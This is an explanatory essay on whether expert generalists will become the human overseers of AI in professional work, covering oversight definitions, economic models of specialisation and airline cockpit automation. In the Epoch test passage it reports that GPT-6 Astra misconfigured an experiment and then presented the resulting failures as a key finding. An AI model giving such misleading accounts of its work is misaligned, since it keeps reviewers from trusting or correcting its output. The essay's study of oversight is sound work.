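# Expert generalists as the human overseers of AI in professional work

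## The claim and the terms it uses

Human oversight of AI means monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an automated system, and having the power to do so. The overseer is the person who holds that power over a given piece of work. AI systems now prepare tax advice, write software, draft contracts and suggest diagnoses, but someone usually still has to review the results and take responsibility for them. Writers on the future of work disagree about who will do this. One forecast is that it will be expert generalists, people with a firm grasp of fundamentals, deep knowledge of several areas, and the ability to judge work in fields that are new to them.

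The head of a small advisory firm might use one AI system to prepare her clients' tax advice, another to draft their contracts, and a third to model their investments. She reads the output, decides what goes to the client, and signs it. One of her tax files might resemble a case from *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI tax agents by Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.) In the case, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concludes that either date meets the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it doesn't mention that she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027. The break requires her to have lived in the condo for two of the five years before the sale, so she could lose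 it if the sale is delayed past then.

Both dates in the answer are correct, but it omits a deadline. To catch the omission, the woman who signs has to know, or at least suspect, that the deadline exists. Her signature also makes her accountable, which means she must explain the outcome if it goes wrong and bear the legal or professional consequences.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly than everyday usage does, as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them, and give them both the understanding to see when action is needed and the control to act. Gaube and colleagues judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. A signature alone would fail that test. They also warn that badly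 designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so.

The forms of oversight differ mainly in how often the person acts. In the most hands-on form, the person approves each decision before it takes effect, which is what keeping a "human in the loop" usually means. Many AI agents work this way, pausing to ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve as the requests keep coming.

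Under monitoring, the system acts by itself and the person steps in when something looks wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot. This spares the person constant requests, but someone who seldom has to act loses track of what the system is doing and is then poorly prepared to take over.

She can also set the goals at the start and review the results at the end. A McKinsey podcast, *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn’t—yet*, calls this sort of position "above the loop". Anyone responsible for several specialisms at once will probably end up working this way, since nobody can approve every step of a tax file, a contract and a financial model in the same hour. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably reveal an agent's errors, and an agent may have deleted a file or moved money before there is any output to review.

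Several people can share this work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight (a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient), systemic oversight (a designer notices that the system's accuracy has drifted over many patients and retrains it) and compliance oversight (a hospital officer enforces the rules). They also rank the goals of oversight by difficulty. The easiest is handover, where the overseer takes control once the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder, because she has to identify the faulty outputs. The hardest is synergy, where she corrects the bad outputs and keeps the good ones, and she and the system do better together than either would alone.

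### Who does the overseeing

A specialist has deep knowledge of one narrow field. A generalist works across many fields, as a primary care physician (PCP) does in treating all common conditions and referring patients to specialists when needed. An expert generalist must also have deep knowledge of several fields, which neither "generalist" nor "jack of all trades" suggests. The software consultancy Thoughtworks uses the term for a kind of engineer and has listed the traits it looks for.

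How hard it is to oversee an AI's work depends on knowledge distance, meaning how far a person's training lies from the field of the work. A tax lawyer has almost none when reading tax advice but a great deal when reading a chest scan. The forecast about expert generalists is in effect a claim that certain people can judge work well even when it is fairly far from their training.

People can also qualify as overseers through training in how AI systems fail. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these oversight experts from domain experts, who know the subject well enough to tell whether an output is accurate. An oversight expert might know that language models invent references or state guesses with confidence, and still be unable to tell whether a dosage is right. A generalist could also acquire this training, but breadth across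 professions does not provide it.

Faas and colleagues take from earlier work by Sterz and others a list of four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

- causal power, the means to intervene
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it
- self-control, which fatigue or drink would undermine
- fitting intentions, the motivation to do the job properly

An employer can grant causal power to anybody. Epistemic access is where the generalist is open to doubt.

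Checking work properly can be hard even with no knowledge distance. Faas and colleagues gave domain experts in psychology and computer science a sample solution and 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, which allows under 15 seconds for each. Many set out to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking where they had found the system to be weak, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops involved only four groups of three and were meant to help design better interfaces, so they provide little evidence of how many errors such people catch. They do show the pressure created by verification cost, which is the time and skill needed to establish whether a piece of work is right. When checking the work takes nearly as much time and skill as doing it, handing it to a machine saves little.

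### How to tell whether an overseer helps

The two most important quantities are the detection rate and the number of wrong overrides. The detection rate is the share of the AI system's errors that the overseer catches. A wrong override is a change by the overseer that makes correct output worse. People who argue for human oversight tend to discuss detection and forget wrong overrides.

A made-up example shows why both count. An AI system produces 100 pieces of work, 10 of them wrong. The overseer catches and repairs 6 of the 10, a detection rate of 60%, but spoils 3 of the 90 that were right. She has helped, because 7 faulty pieces go out instead of 10. Then a better system arrives that makes 1 error in 100, and she catches errors and spoils good work at the same rates as before. On average she now misses 0.4 of an error and adds 3.3 of her own, so the firm sends out 3.7 faulty pieces per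 100, compared with 1 if the system had worked alone.

In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the overseer spoils. She reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

At an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%, she can spoil up to about 6.7% of the correct outputs before she does more harm than good. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.6%. The formula assumes that she repairs every error she catches and that all errors are equally serious. The second assumption is often false, since catching one fatal error may justify a great many harmless changes. Still, the standard an overseer has to meet rises as the system improves, even if the overseer stays the same.

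Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues add a related effect, anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Deskilling happens over a longer period, when people lose a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Mitchell and colleagues think this is serious enough to say that "oversight degrades the overseer". Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, are more cautious because they find the evidence from real workplaces thin and contested. They also point out that earlier tools such as the calculator did not erode the skills people feared they would.

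### The forecast, weak and strong

The weak form of the forecast is that AI lets people work across more fields than before. This has plenty of support and does not require specialists to disappear. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, argued that AI could extend the reach and value of human expertise. CIO's *No more pyramids*, an article for business executives, predicts that AI will let specialists do so much that they become generalists. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* says the work left to humans is framing problems, combining knowledge from different fields, and being sceptical enough of the output to validate it.

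The strong form of the claim says that AI will do specialised work so well and so cheaply that organisations will stop employing people for deep expertise in a narrow field, leaving expert generalists as the only overseers. Few writers state it this strongly. In medicine, the proposal for a "generalist-specialist" physician raises a version of the same issue.

McKinsey's *Rethink management and talent for agentic AI* falls between the two. McKinsey expects generalists to become orchestrators, who design, guide and integrate AI systems across a company's functions. It expects specialists to gain influence by building their knowledge into the workflows that AI agents follow, particularly in law, product development and research. Managers would answer for the performance of agents as well as people, and would also need real expertise in a subject. McKinsey predicts high demand for both excellent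 generalists and deep specialists, and says that generic knowledge will lose value. However, this is a short post from a firm that sells advice on reorganising companies, and it offers no evidence on whether orchestrators can judge the work they oversee.

Whether the strong form of the claim holds depends largely on whether specialists are still needed after their knowledge has been encoded. Anna's case could become a rule in the workflow that whenever a client asks about this tax break, the answer must include the date on which eligibility lapses. The head of the advisory firm would then no longer need to know about the deadline. If specialists could write down everything of this kind, they would no longer be needed, and the strong form would follow. But if the tax code keeps changing, or clients keep bringing situations that no rule covers, someone with the specialist's knowledge has to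 stay to notice what is missing. McKinsey's expectation of continued demand for deep specialists fits this second possibility better.

### Three rival forecasts

One rival proposal is to have specialists check the AI's work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts direct AI well because long careers have taught them to recognise a sound answer and to sense when a confident one is probably wrong. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts over-rely on AI especially in contexts slightly outside their own expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. This is a concern for the generalist proposal because an expert generalist would spend much of the working day in that position, though practice at judging unfamiliar work may reduce the effect.

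Another rival view is that the overseers will be low-skilled monitors. In their lecture *Expertise* (2026), Autor and Thompson compare crossing guards, whose median pay in the United States is $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both jobs largely involve preventing collisions. They argue that expertise commands a price when it is scarce and serves a goal with market value. By this reasoning, if an ordinary attentive person can oversee AI by watching a dashboard and pressing stop, employers have no reason to pay for breadth or depth. But this view depends on verification being easy, and such a monitor would let through an error like Anna's missing deadline.

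The last possibility is that no human overseer adds value. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, include the complete obsolescence of human labour among their scenarios, but stress how hard it is to predict which occupations will thrive. Margondai and colleagues report more direct evidence from experiments in which people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's, and their results vary a great deal. Margondai and colleagues want human work to move towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems, but their evidence can also support the view that overseers add no value. This could happen if overseers did at least as much harm by overriding correct outputs as they did good by correcting wrong ones. The law may keep a person in place regardless, since the European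 Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### How much specialised work AI does in late 2026

AI is already strong enough to make the question urgent. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also note how fast AI is solving very hard open problems in mathematics.

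In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own staff's work, graded by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a poor sign for any plan to let a model be the final judge of its own work.

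An earlier round, published in October, gives a better sense of what an overseer would face. Models got one attempt at each of 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning research, with about as much context as a new employee would get and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would have rejected or revised every output had a human submitted it.

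In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the token budget, the cap on how much text each could generate, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would have looked plausible to a reviewer who saw only the write-up. To reject it, she would have needed to look at the runs or know enough about such experiments to find the number odd.

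Epoch is a single small employer, and both rounds measured whether AI could replace its staff unaided, not how well it works under supervision. The range of tasks AI can do unaided is also growing. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

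## Economic models of which human expertise keeps its value

Without AI, the small advisory firm would need a tax adviser, a lawyer and a financial analyst, because few people can master all three fields. One expert generalist can replace them only if AI weakens people's reasons for specialising and the work it leaves behind is scarce and difficult enough that an employer will pay well for it.

### Why people specialise

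People who concentrate on a narrow range of skills usually get more out of each hour of work. Adam Smith thought the size of the market limited specialization, since a village can't keep a tax lawyer busy. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that other limits usually matter more, especially the cost of coordinating specialists whose work has to fit together. In their example, a historian who specialized in a period of only a few years would know it very well, but she would constantly have to reconcile her findings with those of colleagues working on the years before and after.

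The best size for a team is therefore the point where the gain from dividing the work further no longer covers the extra coordination. A made-up formula shows what AI could change. Suppose a team of *n* people splits a job evenly, and output per person is

100 + *g* × ln(*n*) − *k* × *n*

where *g* is the gain from concentrating and *k* is the coordination cost that each member adds. Output per person peaks at *n* = *g*/*k*. With *g* at 40 and *k* at 10, the best team has four people, each covering a quarter of the work. Now let AI supply so much specialist knowledge that concentrating brings only half the benefit, so that *g* falls to 20. The best team shrinks to two, and each person covers half of the work. This is the basic economic case for generalists.

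But AI can also make coordination easier, for example by briefing the lawyer on what the tax adviser did. If *k* also halves, the best team size returns to four. Human scope widens only if AI reduces the advantage of specialists faster than it reduces the difficulty of coordinating their work.

The growth of knowledge also pushes people to specialise. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors respond by studying for longer, narrowing their fields and working in teams, and Jones found evidence of all three in data on individual inventors. AI could lighten this burden by letting people look up what they once had to learn, but that helps more with producing an answer than with checking one. If the head of the firm asks an AI system to explain the tax rule behind its advice, a gap in the system's knowledge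 may affect both the advice and the explanation.

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, give a reason to expect the opposite of the generalist forecast. They describe language models as a cheap source of "generalist cognition". When an input becomes cheap, its close substitutes lose value and the things that work well alongside it gain value. Hasan and colleagues include deep knowledge of a particular business problem and the capacity for oversight among the things that gain value. On this view, AI competes most directly with people who know a moderate amount about many things, and an expert generalist would have to rely on the depth of her knowledge to escape that competition.

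### Hierarchies that pass problems upwards

Organisations already have a way for a few experts to support a lot of work. In a model that Luis Garicano published in 2000, less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. Economists call this management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

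The expert at the top gains when the workers below her solve more problems alone, because she can then support more of them. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves 80% of problems alone, and the expert needs a tenth of a day for each problem that reaches her. She can support 50 workers, who together send her ten problems a day. If AI agents that solve 98% of their problems replace the workers, she can support 500 agents.

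Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model how introducing AI into such hierarchies affects the whole economy. They assume that every firm can run copies of the same AI and that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. If the AI knows about as much as the people who did the routine work, people move from routine work into problem-solving, and the top experts switch to supporting AI agents. The least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with AI and get help from weaker experts.

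Once the AI knows as much as the earlier problem-solvers, the movement reverses and the weaker experts go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable gain because they get cheap help from the AI, while the most knowledgeable gain in both cases. If the AI may only give advice and not act by itself, the least knowledgeable benefit most, but the economy produces less. For human overseers, this suggests that top positions are secure only for people who know more than the AI, and that fewer people will qualify as it improves.

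However, management by exception depends on the person at the bottom noticing that she is stuck. The agent that missed Anna's deadline showed no sign of being stuck, so someone overseeing AI has to find the exceptions as well as solve them. If the expert with 500 agents must spend 2% of her day reading each one's output, she can cover only about 45 of them. Making the agents more accurate would hardly raise that number, since reading takes nearly all of her time.

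These models also rank everyone on a single scale of knowledge, so they can't distinguish a generalist from a specialist. *The Turing Valley* (2024), by the same two economists, allows for two kinds of knowledge, and a person or machine solves a problem only by knowing enough of both. In this model, people and AI can together solve problems that neither could solve alone.

As an invented example, suppose problems vary evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1 in each of two fields, law and finance, and the AI's knowledge is 0.5 in law and 0.95 in finance. The AI alone solves 47.5% of problems, and a legal specialist with 0.9 in law and 0.4 in finance solves 36%. If the specialist and the AI pool their knowledge perfectly, they solve 85.5%. A generalist with the same total knowledge as the specialist, spread evenly at 0.65 in each field, reaches only 62% with the AI's help, because the AI already knows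 everything she knows about finance. Someone with 0.9 in both fields would match the specialist's result with this AI, and would do just as well with one that was weak in finance instead. Breadth is therefore valuable when it comes with enough depth to exceed the AI's knowledge in whichever field the AI is weak.

### Jobs as bundles of expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson start from the tasks that make up a job. Their model has three main assumptions:

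- Some tasks are generic and anyone can do them, while others need expertise, and a person who can do a hard task can also do every easier one.
- Employers can't freely split a job up, so each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't.
- Once a machine does a task, nobody needs the skill for it any more.

The second assumption explains why professors and lawyers still file their own travel expenses. Filing them takes little skill, but only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

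Automation can therefore make a job either more or less demanding, depending on which tasks it removes. A hypothetical tax preparer has four tasks, each taking ten hours a week. The tasks, rated from 1 to 10 for expertise, are resolving unusual cases (9), calculating the tax due (8), entering client records (2) and booking appointments (1). In this example, 10% of people can work at level 9 and 80% can work at level 2.

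| | Before AI | AI takes the easy tasks | AI takes the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise of the tasks left | 9, 8, 2, 1 | 9, 8 | 2, 1 |
| Average expertise | 5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| People per 100 who qualify | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Hours of labour for the same caseload | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Predicted pay | | rises | falls |
| Predicted employment, relative to other jobs | | falls | rises |

AI saves the same number of hours whether it takes the easy tasks or the hard ones. When it takes the easy tasks, preparers spend the whole week on work that only 10 in 100 people can do. Each preparer handles twice as many cases and earns more, but the number of qualified people hasn't grown, so employment falls relative to other jobs. When AI takes the hard tasks, another 70 in 100 people can apply. Pay drops towards that of other undemanding jobs, and more people do the work.

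The employment prediction holds only if customers buy much more of a service when it becomes cheaper. Autor and Thompson admit that employment in a job could also fall because customers already have all they want of what it produces.

In the model, pay in a job with expert tasks keeps rising as machines take over the easier tasks, then falls at once to the general wage when they take over the last expert task. AI could therefore raise a profession's pay for years and then abruptly eliminate its wage advantage, so today's salaries are a poor guide to which kinds of expertise will last.

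### What happened to the two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who in 1980 both did a lot of routine work that software later took over. Accounting clerks mostly lost the easier part of their job and were left with problem-solving and decisions. The work inventory clerks lost included the harder part of their job, such as calculating prices and tracking stock, which left them counting and moving goods.

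| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson then looked at 303 occupations over the same period, since a pattern in two could be a coincidence. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by how rare the words in each description were, on the theory that specialised work needs specialised vocabulary. When the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%. A rise in required expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% less employment per decade.

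The number of tasks had a separate effect. Jobs that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 14% more employment. This matters for generalists because a job can gain tasks without requiring more expertise. Once Autor and Thompson controlled for the number of tasks, adding easy tasks to a job tended to lower its pay.

The results support the main idea, but the word-based measure works badly for managers and executives. Their job descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans", so they score low on expertise even though the jobs pay well. These jobs involve directing and judging other people's work, which is close to what the generalist forecast describes, so the measure is weakest for the jobs most relevant to that forecast. The data also end in 2018, before AI could do much professional work.

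### When oversight becomes a cheap job

Suppose AI takes over both of the tax preparer's hard tasks, and the firm adds the task of checking the AI's results. If anyone who works at level 2 can do the checking, 80 people in 100 still qualify, and the pay is low. If spotting a missing deadline takes someone at level 9, only 10 qualify, and the pay stays high. The job could have the same title and legal responsibility either way.

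A generalist role therefore pays well only if its tasks are difficult and few people can do them. Breadth alone can make qualified people scarce. If one person in ten can judge tax advice and one in ten can judge contracts, and the two abilities are unrelated, only one in a hundred can do both. But an employer can hire two specialists instead, so a generalist's extra pay is limited to what she saves the firm on a second salary and on coordination costs, which are central to Becker and Murphy's model.

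The order in which machines take over tasks also matters. Autor and Thompson point to Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over most of the thinking and left people with physical work. Robots are now starting to take over that work too, and the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer. Oversight jobs could change in similar ways. If AI took over the routine checks and left only the disputed cases, a dull monitoring job might become an expert one. A reliable automatic check might also make an expert reviewer's job dull.

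### Verification as the new bottleneck

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing improves, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. They expect the cost of automation to fall much faster than the cost of verification. More and more work would then be cheap for AI to do but too expensive for people to check, which they call the "runaway risk zone". In the safe zone, AI can do the work cheaply and people can afford to check it. In the other two zones, AI can't yet do the work cheaply.

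This helps explain why people adopted AI first for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result within seconds. Catalini and colleagues expect the people and firms that can verify results, and those willing to bear the liability if the results are wrong, to earn the most. They recommend that companies have humans set goals, machines do the work, and humans verify it and take responsibility for it. The human role resembles the "above the loop" position in the generalist forecast, but they don't show that a generalist is the best person to fill it, and a firm could also pay an insurer to bear the liability.

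They also doubt that this arrangement would be stable. Firms have an incentive to skip verification when others will bear much of the loss. Experts weaken their own position when they turn their experience into training data, and the loss of entry-level work reduces the supply of new experts. Using a second AI to check the first can create false confidence, because the two may share blind spots.

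Catalini and colleagues' theory may be too pessimistic about the cost of checking. Human reading speed is more or less fixed, but a firm can change what a person has to read. If a tax agent linked each conclusion to the relevant rule, its work would be much quicker to check. The links would help less with an omission like Anna's deadline, because there would be no conclusion to link.

There is some evidence that checking AI work can take longer than doing the work yourself. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which legal experts reviewed AI answers to 185 questions on patent law. The experts said this took them longer than writing correct answers themselves would have. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. But a reviewer who doesn't know which answers are wrong still has to read them all.

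### What a review is worth

Putting money values on the errors an overseer catches and the correct work she spoils gives a simple formula. It is an illustration, not an established result. The value of having someone review one piece of AI work is

*V* = *p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H* − *c*

where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, *f* the rate of wrong overrides, *H* the harm that each of these does, and *c* the cost of the review.

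Suppose an uncaught error costs $10,000 and a wrong override costs $1,000. A specialist catches 80% of errors, spoils 2% of correct work and costs $200 per review. A generalist catches 50%, spoils 4% and costs $80, partly because one person can review several kinds of work without handing files over. All of these figures are invented, including the gap between the two detection rates, which researchers have to measure by experiment. At an error rate of 10%, the specialist's review is worth

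0.10 × 0.80 × $10,000 − 0.90 × 0.02 × $1,000 − $200 = $582

and the generalist's is worth

0.10 × 0.50 × $10,000 − 0.90 × 0.04 × $1,000 − $80 = $384

The table repeats the calculation for better AI systems.

| AI's error rate | Specialist | Generalist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $582 | $384 | Specialist |
| 3% | $21 | $31 | Generalist |
| 1% | −$140 | −$70 | No review |

As the AI improves, the best choice changes from a specialist reviewer to a generalist, and then to no reviewer. The generalist is the best choice only when the AI's error rate is between about 2.4% and 3.4%. If her reviews cost $100 instead of $80, perhaps because she needs longer to check work outside her field, she is not the best choice at any error rate.

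The specialist becomes the better choice again when errors cost more. If an uncaught error costs $100,000, then at an error rate of 1% the specialist's review is worth $580 and the generalist's $380. This suggests that as AI improves, low-stakes work will lose its reviewers first, and specialists will last longest where a single mistake can be disastrous.

The choice also depends on who pays for the mistakes. If the firm in the earlier example bears only a quarter of the $10,000 loss and its clients bear the rest, then at the 10% error rate a specialist's review is worth −$18 to the firm and a generalist's is worth $9. The firm would choose the generalist, although the specialist's review is worth almost $200 more than the generalist's when the clients' losses are included. At an error rate of 5%, the firm would prefer no review. Catalini and colleagues describe this problem, which means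 that employers could move to generalist overseers even where specialists would do more good.

However, a firm can send only some files to specialists. Suppose the AI makes errors in 1% of files, and some method picks out a tenth of the files that contains 80% of the errors. The error rate among those files is 8%, and sending one to a specialist is worth about $422. The best arrangement might then be a generalist who decides which files need a specialist, much as in Garicano's hierarchy. She would need to know where the AI is likely to fail, but not to find every mistake herself. The firm would still have to employ the specialists, so this supports the weak form of the forecast better than the strong one.

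### The argument that messy jobs survive

The models so far assume that a firm can buy oversight one review at a time. In *Messy Jobs*, the economists Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that many jobs will be hard to split up this way, as Owens (2026) reports in *Take the messy job*. They argue that the more tightly a job's tasks depend on one another, the better protected it is from automation. In their view, difficulty gives a job little protection, since computers mastered chess long ago.

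A "clean" job consists of one repeated task that others can easily verify. Garicano's example is truck driving, where other people load the truck and plan the route. A messy job mixes judgement, coordination, accountability and personal relationships. A bank manager for small businesses might let AI research a client's finances, but she needs to understand that research when she meets the client. A radiologist reads scans, but also signs off diagnoses, discusses treatment with colleagues and patients, and trains others.

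In Garicano, Li and Wu's model in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, the effect of AI depends on the cost of separating a task from the rest of the job. When that cost is low, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, AI takes over the task, the human role narrows, and workers receive a smaller share of the income. When it is high, the job stays whole and AI becomes a tool for the person doing it. Princeton's summary of a talk by Garicano lists three things that can hold a job together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can only measure jointly.

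This supports part of the generalist forecast. If a client's tax position affects her contracts and investments, one person who understands all three may serve her better than a specialist in each. Accountability for signing off on the work is also hard to separate from the rest of the job. Both are good reasons to expect firms to keep paying people to direct AI systems and deal with clients.

It gives much less support to the idea that those people will be generalists. The radiologist's job includes many kinds of task, but they all fall within one specialty, and the bank manager also works within one field. The person in a surviving job also may not be able to catch the AI's errors. Clients might keep the head of the advisory firm because they trust her and want a single person to call, even if she would never have noticed Anna's deadline.

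The protection may also be temporary or uneven. Garicano and his co-authors found that productivity rises most when firms break jobs apart, which gives employers a reason to try. Pay can then fall because workers who lose one task compete for those that remain. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a working paper on how firms divide tasks into jobs, adds that a tightly bundled job at the top can survive while the less expert job beneath it disappears. In the advisory firm, the woman who signs might keep her position and use AI to do her junior tax preparer's work.

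## Airline cockpits: specialist crew replaced by automation, pilots left in charge

Airlines have already been through something like the change that the generalist forecast predicts. In the late 1940s, the cockpit on a long ocean flight might hold two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Equipment gradually took over most of the three specialists' work, and two pilots are now responsible for every system on board.

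An airline pilot oversees engines, fuel, electrics, navigation and communications without a specialist's knowledge of each, and machines do the work for most of the flight. She isn't an expert generalist in the full sense, though, because flying is a single profession.

### How the crew shrank

Radio operators, who handled messages in Morse code, left first, once voice radio worked reliably over long distances and pilots could talk to controllers themselves. Navigators worked out the aircraft's position over the ocean from the stars and radio signals. From around 1970, airlines fitted inertial navigation systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's own movements, and stopped carrying navigators.

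Flight engineers stayed in the cockpit longer. *Report of The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces their history to 1933, when Pan American began carrying a mechanic to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. Engineers later controlled engine power and monitored fuel as well. In 1948 US regulators made them compulsory on the heaviest aircraft, although airlines objected that domestic flights no longer needed the engineers' old duties. In 1961 pilots and engineers at one airline disputed who should occupy the third seat, and a federal board sided with the pilots, so pilots were competing for the specialist's place before automation removed it.

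In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule with criteria based on workload and approved the DC-9 jet for two pilots. It approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967. Pilots at several airlines fought to keep a third crew member on the 737, and those at Wien went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two.

The dispute came to a head in 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for two pilots over the objections of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). The next year, after a deal with the union averted a walkout, President Reagan appointed a task force of three aviation experts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981).

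ALPA told the task force that a third person relieved overloaded pilots, watched for other aircraft and covered for a pilot who fell ill. ALPA also argued that automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added work. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automatic systems had removed the need for a third person, who might get bored and distract the other two. The task force noticed that pilots who were used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to two-person crews tended to see no difference.

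It then compared accident rates on scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. An accident counted as crew-related if federal investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
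| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 explained most of it. Some other evidence favoured a third crew member. In near-collisions where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to react, the third member saw it first 37% of the time. Two-person crews also reported straying from their assigned altitude more often, although those reports were voluntary and unverified.

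The task force unanimously concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. Its data support only the claim that two-person and three-person crews had similar safety records. They can't show what a flight engineer would have caught on a particular flight, because the two groups flew mostly different aircraft and none of the accident investigations had considered crew size. The DC-9-80's manufacturer also conceded that its method of measuring workload left out mental effort.

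### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Bainbridge, is about how automation affects the operators who remain, and mental effort is central to it. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants but takes some examples from aircraft. It starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates everything she can. The operator is left with the tasks she couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

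Operators who take over from an automated system need skills they no longer practise. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, so an operator who has watched a machine for years may in effect be a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

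Watching is difficult too, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If the designer installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will struggle to tell which of its decisions are wrong and can at most judge whether they look broadly acceptable.

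Some of these problems may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the people monitoring automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running the plants manually, which later operators would never have. She suggested short periods of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical, and training in general strategies for unforeseen faults. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

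### Which skills pilots keep

Thirty years later, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The volunteers had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Each flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with varying amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight.

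The pilots were somewhat rusty but had mostly kept their ability to read instruments and handle the controls, even though only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the main flying aids switched off.

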